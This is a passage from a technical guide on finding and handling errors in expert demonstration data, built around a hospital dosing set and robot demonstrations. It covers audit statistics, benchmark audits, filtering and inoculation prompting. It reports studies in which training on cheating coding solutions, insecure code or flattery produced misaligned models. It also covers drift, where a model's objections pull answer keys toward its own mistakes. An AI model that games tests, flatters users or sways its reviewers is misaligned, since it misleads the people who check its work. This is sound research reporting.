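error rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If auditors wrongly reject 1% of good answers, the estimate falls from 6.7% to (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or 5.1%. Having a second pharmacist confirm every reported error removes most false alarms and makes this adjustment unnecessary.

A set can contain wrong answers even when an audit of a sample finds none. If the true error rate is r, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers in a row is about (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance is still 5% when r is 1%, so a clean sample of 300 is compatible with about 20 wrong answers in a set of 2,000. If the auditors catch only 60% of errors, the same result is compatible with about 33.

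Rare types of question need their own sample. If 60 of the 2,000 answers are about children, a random sample of 300 will include about nine of them, and nine correct answers are compatible with an error rate of 28%. The group could instead check all 60, along with 240 of the other 1,940. Suppose it finds six errors among the answers about children (10%) and seven among the others (2.9%). Each rate then has to count in proportion to its share of the full set:

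0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 2.9% ≈ 3.1%

Simply dividing 13 errors by 300 answers would give 4.3%, because the sample contains far more answers about children than the full set does.

### Confident learning

At an error rate of 4%, an auditor who picks answers at random finds one error in every 25. A search tries to put the wrong answers at the top of the pile. One widely used method for labels is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021. It looks for labels that contradict what a model has learned from the rest of the data. If the pharmacists had labelled prescriptions "safe", "too high" or "too low", it would work as follows:

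1. Divide the prescriptions into five parts. Train a model on four of them, have it predict the labels in the fifth, and rotate until every prescription has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each label, take all the prescriptions that carry it and average the probability that the model gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each prescription, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable of them. Flag the prescription if this label differs from the recorded one.

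Suppose the threshold for "too high" is 0.7. If someone labelled a prescription "safe" and the model assigns "too high" a probability of 0.85, the method flags it. Having a separate threshold for each label compensates for a model that is generally more confident about one label than another.

The flags miss many errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had experts examine photographs from ImageNet, including some that the method had not flagged. The method had left 89% of the images unflagged, and about 16% of those were mislabelled. Including these errors raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 6% to nearly 20%.

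*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a similar gap for a collection of scanned documents. A review of all 40,000 test pages found that 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. Confident learning, run with eleven models, gave estimates of 2.0% to 6.0% for the share of wrong labels. With default settings, it found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels.

Many flags are also false alarms. *Wake Vision* (2024), which presents an image collection for very small computer-vision models, reports that a manual check of 1,672 flagged test images found 267 real errors. Across the validation and test sets, 12% to 16% of flags were correct. The paper concluded that checking the flags took too much human work to use the method on the much larger training sets.

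Confident learning is also poorly suited to finding shared errors, because a model trained on mostly outdated labels will predict those labels and may flag the few correct ones as errors. The method works only with labels from a fixed list, so the group would first have to reduce each written answer to something like a dose category.

### Flags from many models

Models that learned from other data can provide a more independent check. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten language models on eight cybersecurity tests with a total of 48,662 questions. They flagged a question when at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same one and it differed from the answer key. An AI model with access to official security sources then checked most of the flags, and two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. One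 flagged question was about the total length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The models answered 52, but the answer key gave 60.

In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) checked 3,465 questions about classical Islamic scholarship for possible errors. They sent a question back to their experts if two leading models both scored poorly on it, if two AI judges gave the same answer very different marks, or if the question did not match its source passage.

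A more statistical method comes from the design of school examinations. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), the starting point is that people usually sum up a model's performance on a test in one average score. This makes sense if the test measures a single ability. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

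where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A better model has a better chance on every question, so results on any one question should rise with results on the others. If strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the reference answer may be wrong.

Suppose six models score 90, 85, 80, 60, 55 and 50 on a dosing test. On one question, the best three give the current dose and the other three give an outdated one that matches the reference answer. The correlation between passing this question and the total score is −0.96, so the question would go to the top of the review list.

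Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine tests, using 40 to 91 models per test, and asked experts to review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. The faults included misread numerals in a Thai exam, where text-recognition software had confused the similar-looking symbols for three and seven. On a set of school mathematics problems, the grading software had rejected "$7.00" because the reference answer was "$7". No single statistic found every faulty question, and results improved with more models and more varied ones. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. A sound question can also have a negative correlation, for instance if it tests a skill that the rest of the test does not.

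The share of flags that proved right varied widely:

| Material | Reason for the flag | Flags checked | Share that were real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wake Vision* test images | Confident learning | 1,672 | 16% |
| Cybersecurity questions (Berriche and colleagues) | Most models agreed on another answer | 998 | 24% |
| Islamic scholarship (Gaben and colleagues) | Low scores, disagreement between AI judges, or a mismatched passage | 462 | 24% |
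| Nine AI tests (Truong and colleagues) | Unusual pattern of passes and failures | 50 per test | Up to 84% |

The 84% figure comes from the most successful of the nine tests and includes faults in grading software as well as in questions and answers. In the cybersecurity tests, the reference answer was right for 65% of the flagged questions, even though most of the models gave a different answer. Replacing every flagged answer with the models' answer would therefore have added more errors than it removed.

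### From flags to an error rate

None of these percentages is an error rate for a whole dataset. Berriche and colleagues say this about their own 23.8%, which covers only questions that many models had answered differently from the reference. Their 238 confirmed errors are 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but that is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged questions.

To estimate the error rate of the whole set, the hospital group also has to sample the answers its search did not flag, as Northcutt and colleagues did with ImageNet. Suppose the search flags 200 of the 2,000 answers, and auditors find 50 errors among them. They then check a random 150 of the 1,800 unflagged answers and find three errors, or 2%. At that rate, the unflagged answers would contain about 36 errors, bringing the total to about 86, or 4.3% of the set. Checking the flagged tenth of the answers therefore found more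 than half of the estimated errors.

### Audits of expert-written tests

Since 2025, several teams have audited difficult tests that experts wrote for AI models. These audits also matter for expert demonstrations, because the test writers were specialists who wrote carefully and often had reviewers.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited physicists, mostly at Yale University, to audit six physics tests. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. For four of the tests, the physicists examined only questions on which the graders had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They sorted the rejections by cause:

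| Test | Rejected questions | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer rejected by the grader | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of 250 cases. In PHYBench, the grading software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. Anyone who uses a model's failures to find bad reference answers should therefore rule out grading errors first.

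The faulty questions resemble the problems the hospital group has to guard against. One author derived the right formula but then made an arithmetic slip and recorded −√2 instead of 2 − √2. Another asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions to use, although their results differ by a factor of four. A dosing question that does not say which body weight to use has the same kind of fault. A third author asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave no distance or speed.

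Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on the cause for 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of these disputes, both reviewers agreed that the model was not wrong and differed only on whether the test or the grader was at fault. They disagreed about whether the model was wrong on the other 22, about 11% of the 196. The reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review of each question, which may have influenced them.

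After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, although its average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The original score covers 202 questions, and the new one covers the 116 that remained after the team removed the faulty ones. Removing questions that the model had failed was bound to raise its score. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly and lost the mark because the reference answer was wrong.

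Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter theory (the physics of solids and liquids), allows a fairer comparison. Reviewers examined all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them, and outlined their own approach before reading each reference solution. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same model's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with the same grader and almost the same questions. Some repairs added a missing assumption, which may have made those questions a little easier, but without it they often had no single right answer.

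In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, audited all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. For items that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and another expert chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The team marked the other 689 as uncertain and recorded what kind of specialist might settle each one.

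Some of the 1,143 revised items had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. Most of the faulty answers were simply incorrect. For example, the reference answer to one medical question placed the damage that had paralysed an eye-movement nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem. Most models' scores rose by 7–10 percentage points on the full exam and by 30–40 points on items whose question or answer had changed.

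When strong models kept failing an item, Zhai and colleagues had experts review it again, but they did not count agreement between models as proof that an answer was right. An item needed positive evidence to pass, not just a failure to find a fault. The hospital group could use the same three categories and keep uncertain answers out of the test set until someone with the right expertise had settled them.

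### Errors that the model shares

Auditing only the questions that a model fails misses any wrong reference answer that the model matched. Suppose a dosing test has 100 questions, ten of them with wrong reference answers. Models A and B each answer 80 of the other 90 correctly. On the ten faulty questions, B gives the right dose every time, while A gives the same outdated dose as the reference on three. If auditors examine only A's failures, they remove the other seven faulty questions. On the remaining 93, A scores 83 (89%) and B scores 80 (86%), although B is the better model.

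In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, nobody examined the 104 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. The 86 questions found faulty, about 43% of the 202, are therefore a minimum. A model is unlikely to match a wrong formula by accident, but it could match a wrong answer if the question was multiple-choice or the published answer was in its training data.

The same bias affects a search for errors in training data. A model trained on public text may have learned the outdated dosing table, in which case it will not flag answers based on that table. Most of the errors left in the set will be ones the model already makes, so further training will reinforce them. Adding a random sample of the answers the model did not flag to the review and checking answers directly against the current guideline both expose this problem.

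### Experts reviewing a model's objections

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models challenge experts' answers and the experts decide who is right. The experts were doctoral students who had published in the relevant field. They judged whether the scientific literature supported sentences in long research reports written by AI systems, and each expert proposed the research questions for the reports she would check. Checking a single difficult claim could take hours.

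The researchers hid 143 check items among the 621 claims in the main test set. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of the check items correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

The experts then went through three rounds of a procedure that Huang and colleagues call audit-then-score:

1. A model judges every claim and compares its verdicts with the recorded ones.
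2. Where they differ, the model submits its verdict with reasons and evidence.
3. An expert compares these with the recorded verdict and its reasons, and accepts the change only if the model's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the answers, and the model receives its score against that version.

A stronger AI system made the objections in each round. Accuracy rose every time, while the work shrank:

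| Round | Source of objections | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on check items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Review 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Review 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Review 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three reviews together took about half as long as the first judgement. The whole project took more than 400 hours, including the researchers' own annotation. In a simulation using the same decisions, reviewing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round gave 89.5% after the third round, while reviewing a quarter gave 76.2%.

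Huang and colleagues also tracked how the experts responded to the models. The totals match the first review:

| Expert's original verdict | Model's verdict | Expert's final verdict | Share of check items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

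The model misled an expert on four of the 143 check items (2.8%). This could happen only on the 23 items where the expert was right and the model was wrong, so the experts accepted about 17% of the wrong objections. They accepted 80% of the right ones (32 of 40). The review corrected none of the items that both the expert and the model got wrong.

The study's main weakness is its check items. The researchers made 120 of the 143 by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as reversing cause and effect or crediting a finding to the wrong source. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84% on them. The experts' score of 60.8% therefore mostly reflects how many inserted errors they missed, and is a poor measure of their accuracy on ordinary claims, of which 27% were unsupported. An expert who catches 55% of errors and accepts 90% of sound claims would score about 61%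 on the check items but about 81% on ordinary claims.

Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, although the researchers based them on mistakes they had seen in real reports, and the experts confirmed 99.3% of the check items after learning how they were made. By the third review, the experts were also looking at the same claims for the fourth time. The study had no comparison group that reviewed the claims again without a model's objections, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the models. The drop from 621 claims to 182 suggests that the objections at least directed the experts' attention to the right places.

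For the hospital group, the result is a reason to have its pharmacists spend some of their time reviewing objections instead of all of it writing. Checking a specific claim that a dose is outdated, with the relevant page attached, takes much less effort than searching 2,000 answers for outdated doses.

### Drift towards the models

Each time the experts accept a model's objection, the recorded answers move closer to that model's answers. This is harmless if they accept only correct objections, but if they also accept some wrong ones, the recorded answers can come to include the model's mistakes. The model's score then rises even though its answers are no more accurate.

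Whether a review helps depends on how good the answers already are. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time challenges the pharmacists' answers, its mistakes are independent of theirs, and the auditors accept 80% of right objections and 17% of wrong ones, as in the first review of *DeepFact*:

| Wrong answers before | Errors corrected | New errors accepted | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
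| 80 of 2,000 | 58 | 33 | 55 |
| 40 of 2,000 | 29 | 33 | 44 |

A model that improves a mediocre set makes a good one slightly worse, because a good set has few errors to correct and many right answers that the model could wrongly change. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues start a new review only if the model does better than the current answers on the hidden check items. They also plan to have experts re-examine the set whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, since repeated updates could tune it to a model's style of reasoning or searching. Each version has a number so that people can compare models on the same one.

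These precautions are sensible, but hidden check items detect drift only on the kinds of question they cover. An inserted error has a clear right answer, so these items would not show whether a model's arguments had gradually led pharmacists to add more warnings to every reply. Huang and colleagues also intend to leave most future updates to AI auditors, with experts stepping in periodically. In their tests, AI auditors improved on the verdicts of the models they reviewed, but the auditor and the challenger may both make a mistake that a pharmacist would notice.

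The evidence on whether drift has already occurred is mixed. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, raised the objections in the last two reviews and later scored 83.4% on the revised test, while the best competing system scored 69.1%. Some of that lead could come from its influence on the answers. However, SmolAgents raised the objections in the first review and scored only 68.8%, so influencing the answers did not guarantee a high score.

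Tests on other data sets offer some reassurance. On ExpertQA, a set of claims that experts had labelled earlier, Huang and colleagues picked 30 disputes between the system and the labels and asked experts to judge them without seeing the old label or the system's verdict or argument. The experts sided with the system in 28, though they could use search engines and language models, so their judgements were not fully independent of AI. On another set, of scientific claims, the researchers examined only the cases in which the system disagreed with the labels, and raised their estimate of its accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher estimate is still biased, because any wrong label that the system had matched counted in its favour.

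The hospital group can reduce drift by hiding which answer came from the model. An auditor who sees two doses in random order, each with its reasons but not its source, has to judge the reasons. The group should also plant some wrong objections to answers it has already verified, to measure how often its auditors accept them. If the rate is 17%, the group can use it to calculate whether another round is likely to do more good than harm. For the final score of any model that took part in the review, the group should use a separate set of questions that the model had no chance to revise.

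## Filtering, weighting and modelling flawed demonstrations

After the audit, the hospital group knows that some answers are wrong and suspects that others are. If a pharmacist can supply the right dose, correcting the answer is usually best, because the question then stays in the training set. But the group may not have time to rework hundreds of suspect answers, and nobody can edit a clumsy robot movement into a skilful one. The group can then drop a poor demonstration, give it less weight in training, mark it as flawed, or try to infer what the expert meant to do.

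### Scores for choosing what to drop

A demonstration can end with a correctly filled syringe and still teach a robot poor technique. Robotics researchers have therefore developed scores that rank demonstrations on more than task success.

The simplest quality scores for robot demonstrations use only the recorded path of the robot's hand. Hesitant operators make jerky corrections, which show up as high frequencies when software breaks the movement down into waves. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) adds up the power of each movement across all frequencies and drops the half of the demonstrations with the highest totals.

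They tested this on two simulated tasks, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each task had 300 demonstrations from RoboMimic, a public collection, and 300 from novices. When the robot received exact object positions, dropping half of the novices' data raised success from 31% to 86% with the can and from 44% to 79% with the nut. The gains were smaller when the robot had only camera images. On the better RoboMimic data, the change in success ranged from −2 to +9 percentage points. Five older adults also each taught a real robot to open a microwave. Dropping 40% of their demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%.

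However, the score may not measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, power summed over all frequencies depends only on how many positions the recording contains and how far each is from the origin. Shuffling these positions would make the movement much jerkier without changing the total. Unless the software did something the published formula omits, the score mainly reflects how long a demonstration lasted and where the hand was. It would still catch novices' long struggles, but it would also penalise a slow, careful expert. A score that measured smoothness would count only the high frequencies.

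**DemInf.** Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations by how much the situation reveals about the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are, and H(A | S) measures how uncertain the action remains to someone who knows the situation. Suppose the needle is equally often too far left and too far right. A technician who always corrects it has an H(A) of 1 bit and an H(A | S) of 0, so her score, the difference between the two, is 1 bit. A technician who picks a direction at random scores 0, and so does one who always moves left.

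Situations are recorded as camera images and sensor readings, so DemInf first trains networks to compress each situation and each short action sequence into a few numbers. It then uses each recorded moment's nearest neighbours to estimate that moment's contribution to the total, and averages these contributions over the demonstration. The method needs only the recordings, but it assumes that every demonstration completes the task. It can favour a demonstration with long pauses, because standing still is very predictable.

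On the simulated can task, robots trained on the demonstrations DemInf selected succeeded over 10% more often than robots trained on all of them. Hejna and colleagues also recorded real demonstrations of two tasks, half of them deliberately poor. Training on the half that DemInf chose worked better than training on a random half, but in one task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than either. Hejna and colleagues suggest that robots needed more images to learn this harder task, even images from poor demonstrations. With 15 trials per robot, the slight difference could also be due to chance.

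**CUPID.** A demonstration's effect on the trained robot is a more direct measure of its value. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply it in four steps:

1. Train a robot on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it and record whether each run succeeds (+1) or fails (−1).
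3. Estimate how much each demonstration raised the probability of the actions in each run.
4. Multiply each of these influences by the outcome of its run, and average the products.

Suppose the syringe robot succeeds in three test runs and fails in two. If a demonstration has an influence of 0.2 on each success and 0.5 on each failure, its score is (3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5) / 5 = −0.08, which makes the demonstration a candidate for removal. Agia and colleagues used 100 test runs in simulation and 25 on a real robot. Calculating the scores takes about as much computation as training the robot.

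In one real-world test of CUPID, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. In the training data, each motion usually appeared with a particular background colour, and the robot learned to rely on the colour. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84%, while DemInf brought almost no improvement.

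Agia and colleagues found that intuitive quality measures can give worse results than choosing demonstrations at random. On RoboMimic, DemInf kept demonstrations that people had rated more highly than those CUPID kept, yet robots trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. The benefit of dropping data also varied by task. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but on the nut task, removing almost any demonstrations harmed performance.

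*Quality over Quantity* (QoQ; Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test runs with 10 to 20 trusted demonstrations. Every training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. QoQ compares the gradient of each recorded moment with those of all the trusted moments and keeps the highest similarity. A demonstration's score is the mean of these values over its moments. Using each moment's average similarity to the trusted moments, instead of the highest, gave worse results, since a trusted example of lifting is little help in judging a reaching movement.

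QoQ selected almost only successful recordings from a set of 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of the can task. A robot trained on its selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. On a real robot that had to grasp a banana, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%. Selection was easier in these tests because the bad recordings were outright failures, which a person could have spotted, and because QoQ was given the number of successful recordings to keep. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several selection sizes when that number is unknown.

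| Score | What it needs | Good demonstrations it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Positions of the robot's hand | Slow, careful ones |
| DemInf | Recordings of completed tasks | Unusual or varied strategies |
| CUPID | A trained robot and 25–100 test runs with known outcomes | Those that help only in conditions missing from the test runs |
| QoQ | A trained robot and 10–20 trusted demonstrations | Strategies missing from the trusted set |

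The published comparisons conflict. Sojib and colleagues tested three of the scores on both simulated tasks, dropping half the data each time. The average success rate was 58% without filtering, 74% with their own score, 71% with DemInf and 53% with CUPID. Some loss on the nut task is consistent with CUPID's own results, but CUPID also lowered success on the novices' can data from 31% to 21%, while the other two scores more than doubled it. One possible reason is that CUPID has few successes to learn from when the robot usually fails.

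Each of these comparisons comes from researchers promoting their own method, so the hospital group should run its own comparison. It can train one robot on all the demonstrations, one on the chosen selection and one on a random selection of the same size. The frequency score is a reasonable method to try first because it took about 10 seconds per data set, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID.

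Lee and colleagues tested QoQ only on robots, but its calculation also works for a language model. The group could use 100 verified dosing answers as the trusted set and send the lowest-scoring answers to a pharmacist instead of deleting them unread.

### How filtering can delete the best strategy

In another experiment by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to push a recycling bin into place under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations, and in the rest they picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A robot trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time.

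DemInf did not help, because it rated the pick-and-place demonstrations as worse for being more varied. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, which raised success to between 84% and 88%. When the researchers gave equal weight to CUPID's score and a measure of quality, the robot went back to sliding. CUPID had an advantage because its test runs used the altered bin. With only the original recordings, it could not have identified the problem either.

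Filtering can also remove examples of recovery. Suppose 20 of the technicians' 200 recordings show someone backing the needle away from the stopper and trying again. These recordings are longer and less smooth, so a rule that drops the worst 40 could delete all 20. The robot would then have no example of how to recover. *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which inefficient demonstrations made a robot more reliable because they covered more situations.

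Sorting the recordings by type before ranking them reduces this risk. If the group drops the worst 20% within each type, 16 recoveries remain. A technician should also watch a sample of the rejected recordings, because a strategy that nobody thought to list as a type can disappear unnoticed. The group should drop whole recordings rather than single moments. When Lee and colleagues selected single moments, they got too many moments of the robot grasping and too few of it reaching.

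In written answers, a new rule that only a few pharmacists follow is the equivalent of a rare strategy. Filtering by a score that rewards consistency would remove these pharmacists' correct doses first.

### Weighting by estimated expertise

Weighting keeps every demonstration but lets some count for less:

loss(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Suppose 500 of the 2,000 dosing answers are suspect and 20% of them are wrong, while only 2% of the other 1,500 are. With equal weights, wrong answers make up 6.5% of the training signal. Giving the suspect answers a weight of 0.2 reduces this to 3.1%. Dropping them reduces it to 2%, but also removes 400 correct answers. Weighting works best when other answers cover the same subject. If a wrong answer is the only one about a rare drug, the model may still learn the wrong dose, only more slowly.

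The weights can come from check items or from the demonstrations. Sojib and Begum's method trains a robot while adjusting a weight between 0 and 1 for each demonstration. The weights must add up to roughly the number of demonstrations the developer believes to be good, so the method gives high weights to those that are easiest to imitate together. It assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and resemble each other more. Both assumptions fail when most experts make the same error.

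Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do not need a majority of good demonstrations. They treat each person's data as a mixture of optimal and poor behaviour, in which person i behaves optimally a share αᵢ of the time. Suppose Anna has an α of 0.9 and Ben has one of 0.3. Anna uses a certain grip in 83% of her recordings, and Ben uses it in 41% of his. If g is how often the grip appears in optimal behaviour and b is how often it appears in poor behaviour, then:

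0.9g + 0.1b = 0.83
0.3g + 0.7b = 0.41

The solution is g = 0.9 and b = 0.2, so the grip is a sign of good work. The α values are unknown at first, so the method starts from random guesses. It trains a network to predict who produced each recorded action, uses the network to estimate which actions are optimal, recalculates each α from those estimates, and repeats these steps.

This becomes much harder when everyone is similarly weak. If Anna's α were 0.12 and Ben's were 0.08, the grip would appear in 28.4% of her recordings and 25.6% of his, and chance could easily hide the difference. Pan and colleagues tested both cases with six simulated demonstrators on standard movement tasks. When the true α values ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, most were off by around 0.1, which is as large as the average α.

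The method overestimated the weak demonstrators. Only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled optimal were optimal, depending on the task. These demonstrators were both weak and similar to each other, and the experiment does not show how much each factor contributed. Letting the learner practise in the simulator and rescoring the demonstrations raised the share to at least 88%. In this phase, however, the researchers set the method to keep the top 10% of actions. This matched the true share of optimal actions, which a hospital would not know.

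The estimates can also be exactly reversed, with the worst demonstrator rated best. To detect this, Pan and colleagues have an expert check five recorded actions, although checking just one worked about as well.

### Marking flawed examples

A flawed answer can still be useful for training. For example, a pharmacist may explain kidney dosing clearly but take the dose from an outdated table. Developers could add "Use the 2019 dosing table" to that question during training and leave the instruction out afterwards. The aim is for the model to adopt the pharmacist's style of explanation generally, but give the old dose only when asked to.

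Two research groups developed this idea separately in 2025 and call it inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. If a model gives an outdated dose a probability of 0.1, the loss at that token is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

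An instruction protects only against the behaviour it describes. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects. But the model still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed. A similarly general instruction might keep the pharmacists' errors from spreading to other subjects, but the model might still repeat the wrong doses.

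Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of flawed data in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, every programming solution passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained no honest solutions. The method also reduced flattery, rude replies and reliance on a misleading clue.

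The results depended heavily on wording. In the flattery experiment, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. The best instructions were usually those that brought out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training, so developers can compare candidates without training a model on each one. This test fails if the model refuses to comply. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to bring out behaviour such as bad medical advice, possibly because the model refused. Developers must also know what the flaw is. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

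The unwanted behaviour can also return without an explicit request. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation instruction can trigger misalignment, even if they are harmless or mean the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related method that teaches the model an invented word for the unsafe context. Mentioning a quarantine raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions.

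In the hospital's case, a ward question that happened to mention 2019 might bring back the old dose, so the group would need to test many variations of the instruction. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), suppressed behaviour returns most strongly when a prompt produces internal activity similar to that produced by the instruction. Similarity in internal activity predicted this better than similarity in wording did, so measuring it could help testers choose their prompts.

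Adding the instruction to every example may also teach the model to show the good behaviour only on request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add it only to examples that may be flawed. They repeat a small set of clean examples more often and pair these with varied ordinary prompts. With 100 verified answers among 2,000, each verified answer would appear about five times, and together they would make up a quarter of the training data. In their experiments, this worked about as well as using five to ten times as many different clean examples without repetition.

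*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared both versions on a sports task. The table gives the strength of the unwanted behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the share of the wanted behaviour that survived:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction on every example | Instruction only on suspect examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.89; 90% | 0.29; 19% | 0.14; 96% |
| Gemma | 0.77; 95% | 0.19; 14% | 0.12; 77% |
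| OLMo | 0.43; 50% | 0.42; 26% | 0.24; 49% |

Adding the instruction to every example removed most of the wanted behaviour in Qwen and Gemma and had no benefit in OLMo. Adding it selectively worked better in all three models. The main weakness of the selective approach is that some flawed examples may be mistaken for clean ones, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues found much more damaging than giving clean examples an unnecessary instruction. Anyone in doubt about an answer should therefore mark it as suspect.

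### Inferring what the expert meant

A model that imitates actions learns nothing explicit about their purpose, even if the actions were carefully selected. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the goal behind the actions as a reward function, then looks for the policy that best achieves it. In principle, this policy can be better than every demonstration.

The method needs a model of human error, or it would treat every slip as intentional. A common choice is:

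P(action | situation) ∝ e^(β × Q(situation, action))

Q is the total reward a person can expect after taking an action, and β is how reliably she picks better actions. With a β of 0 she chooses at random, and with a very high β she almost never makes a mistake. Suppose a technician aims for the centre of the stopper 90% of the time and the edge 10% of the time. The difference in Q between centre and edge, multiplied by β, is then ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference is 2.2 if β is 1 and 4.4 if β is 0.5, so her choices alone don't show whether she is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

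This model also assumes that people choose the best action more often than any other. A pharmacist who learned an outdated dosing table writes the wrong dose nearly every time, so the method would infer that she wants that dose. If the model of error included her false belief, the method could infer that she is aiming for a safe blood level and work out the right dose from the current table.

But someone has to supply that model of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from her mistakes. They describe a person as a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Suppose p is a good planner and the person's goal is R. Now define a perverse planner, p′, that always does what p would do for the opposite goal:

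p′(R) = p(−R)

Give the perverse planner the goal −R, and it behaves exactly like the good planner with the goal R:

p′(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

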